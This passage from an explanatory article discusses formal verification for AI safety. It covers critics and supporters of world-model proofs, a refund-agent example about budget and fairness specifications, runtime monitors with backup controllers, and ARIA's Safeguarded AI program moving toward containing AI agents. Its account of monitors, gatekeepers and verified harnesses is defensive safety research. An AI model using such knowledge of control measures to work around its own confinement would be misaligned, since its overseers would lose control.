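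Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the framework itself. Even after proving something about a world model, someone must still show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying specific threats directly. Supporters of formal modeling can answer that people have to state their assumptions to write a model, which lets others examine them. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research program, proposes tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also wants monitors that compare new observations with the model while the system runs. For example, a monitor could detect that an intruder has started to turn, so the straight-line proof no longer applies, but this helps only if there is enough time left to take a different action.

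Models of people raise the same difficulty. The refund agent's model can allow customers to write anything, which is certainly accurate and is enough for the budget proof. Proving that most customers will accept the agent's decisions would require a model that predicts how people react. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and models that can express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. But if nobody knows how customers react, a model that reflects this uncertainty has to allow such a wide range of probabilities that the proof may establish very little.

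Some people hope to use AI to write verified software instead of deploying generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doesn't expect it to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so learned systems and their risks will remain. Ammann's plan avoids part of this problem by keeping the learned system. For example, a neural network could control a power grid while a monitor watches it and a simpler backup controller takes over when necessary. The proof would cover the combination.

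For the network itself, she suggests *neural certificates*. One kind is a function that gives each state a number and guarantees stability if that number keeps falling as the system runs. A second network can learn such a function, and a small checker can confirm that the function works. This approach suits power grids, where engineers can define "stable", but it doesn't cover tasks for which nobody can write the specification.

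Hatfield-Dodds adds that people won't keep using a capable AI only as a tool. Anyone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying that action out. A verified harness partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't constrain someone who runs the model without the harness.

Some people who apply formal methods to AI security have a more limited aim, which is to verify the software that protects power grids and networks and the software that confines AI agents. They don't expect to prove that an AI system is good, or even to verify the learned model. They want verification to be one layer of defense among several, because an attacker can exploit anything the specification omits. For example, a program that never prints a password may still reveal it through the time it takes to answer.

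This case has the best evidence. Ammann points to HACMS, a US military research program in which attackers tried for a long time to break into systems with verified components, including a helicopter that used seL4. The verified components withstood the attacks. This result doesn't refute Hatfield-Dodds, who also supports verification as one of several approaches.

### Two requests

The supporters are mostly right about the request "Never exceed the budget". The shop first has to decide what counts as spending, since a free replacement kettle also costs it money. If it counts only transfers made by the payment tool, the specification takes one line. The proof's main assumption about the world is about the payment tool, and the shop can check that assumption against its bank statement every day.

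"Treat customers fairly" has several possible formal versions that conflict. The shop might require the agent to approve the same share of claims from new and regular customers. Suppose 80 of 100 claims from regular customers are valid, but only 60 of 100 from new customers. An agent that decides every claim correctly breaks the rule, because it approves 80% of claims from regular customers and 60% from new ones. To follow the rule, it would have to decide at least 20 claims wrongly.

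The shop could instead require that two customers with the same evidence receive the same refund. An agent that refuses every refund would satisfy this requirement. Even combined with the shop's refund policy, the requirement doesn't settle whether a customer who missed the deadline because of a hospital stay should get an exception. Some people would call the exception fair, and others would call it unfair to customers who missed the deadline for reasons they didn't mention.

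Existing specification languages can already express both rules, so a richer language wouldn't help here. People still need to agree on which rule to use. Ammann recognizes this problem and wants methods that let the people affected discuss acceptable risks and bargain over competing preferences. If customers and the shop agree on a rule, engineers can try to prove that the agent follows it. The proof would show only that the agent follows that rule, so it would give people who reject the rule no reason to call the agent fair.

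Keles doubts that user-facing software has any single notion of correctness, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engineer can test the engine against clear requirements, but no formula defines a good seat. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". The shop could honestly advertise that its agent never sees a customer's name before deciding a claim, or that a person reviews every refusal. Engineers can state both safeguards exactly, and both are worthwhile, but neither guarantees fair treatment.

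### ARIA's program in 2026

ARIA, a British public research agency, runs the largest attempt described here to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the program's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple designed the program and was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

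The program has since canceled its plan to develop specialized AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for mathematical modeling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for uses involving physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

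By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. These projects are close to the limited argument that proof can serve as one layer of defense.

ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and, according to Ammann, the lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers, so the change is not an admission that the critics were right about world models. The program still pays for research on world models, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on certifying AI agents "in the world". But by dropping the later round on physical systems, ARIA gave up what would probably have been the most direct test of its original idea.

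Some smaller tests continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies to test AI systems based on those models. The program is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether progress in AI will justify another round of funding for uses beyond cybersecurity before then.
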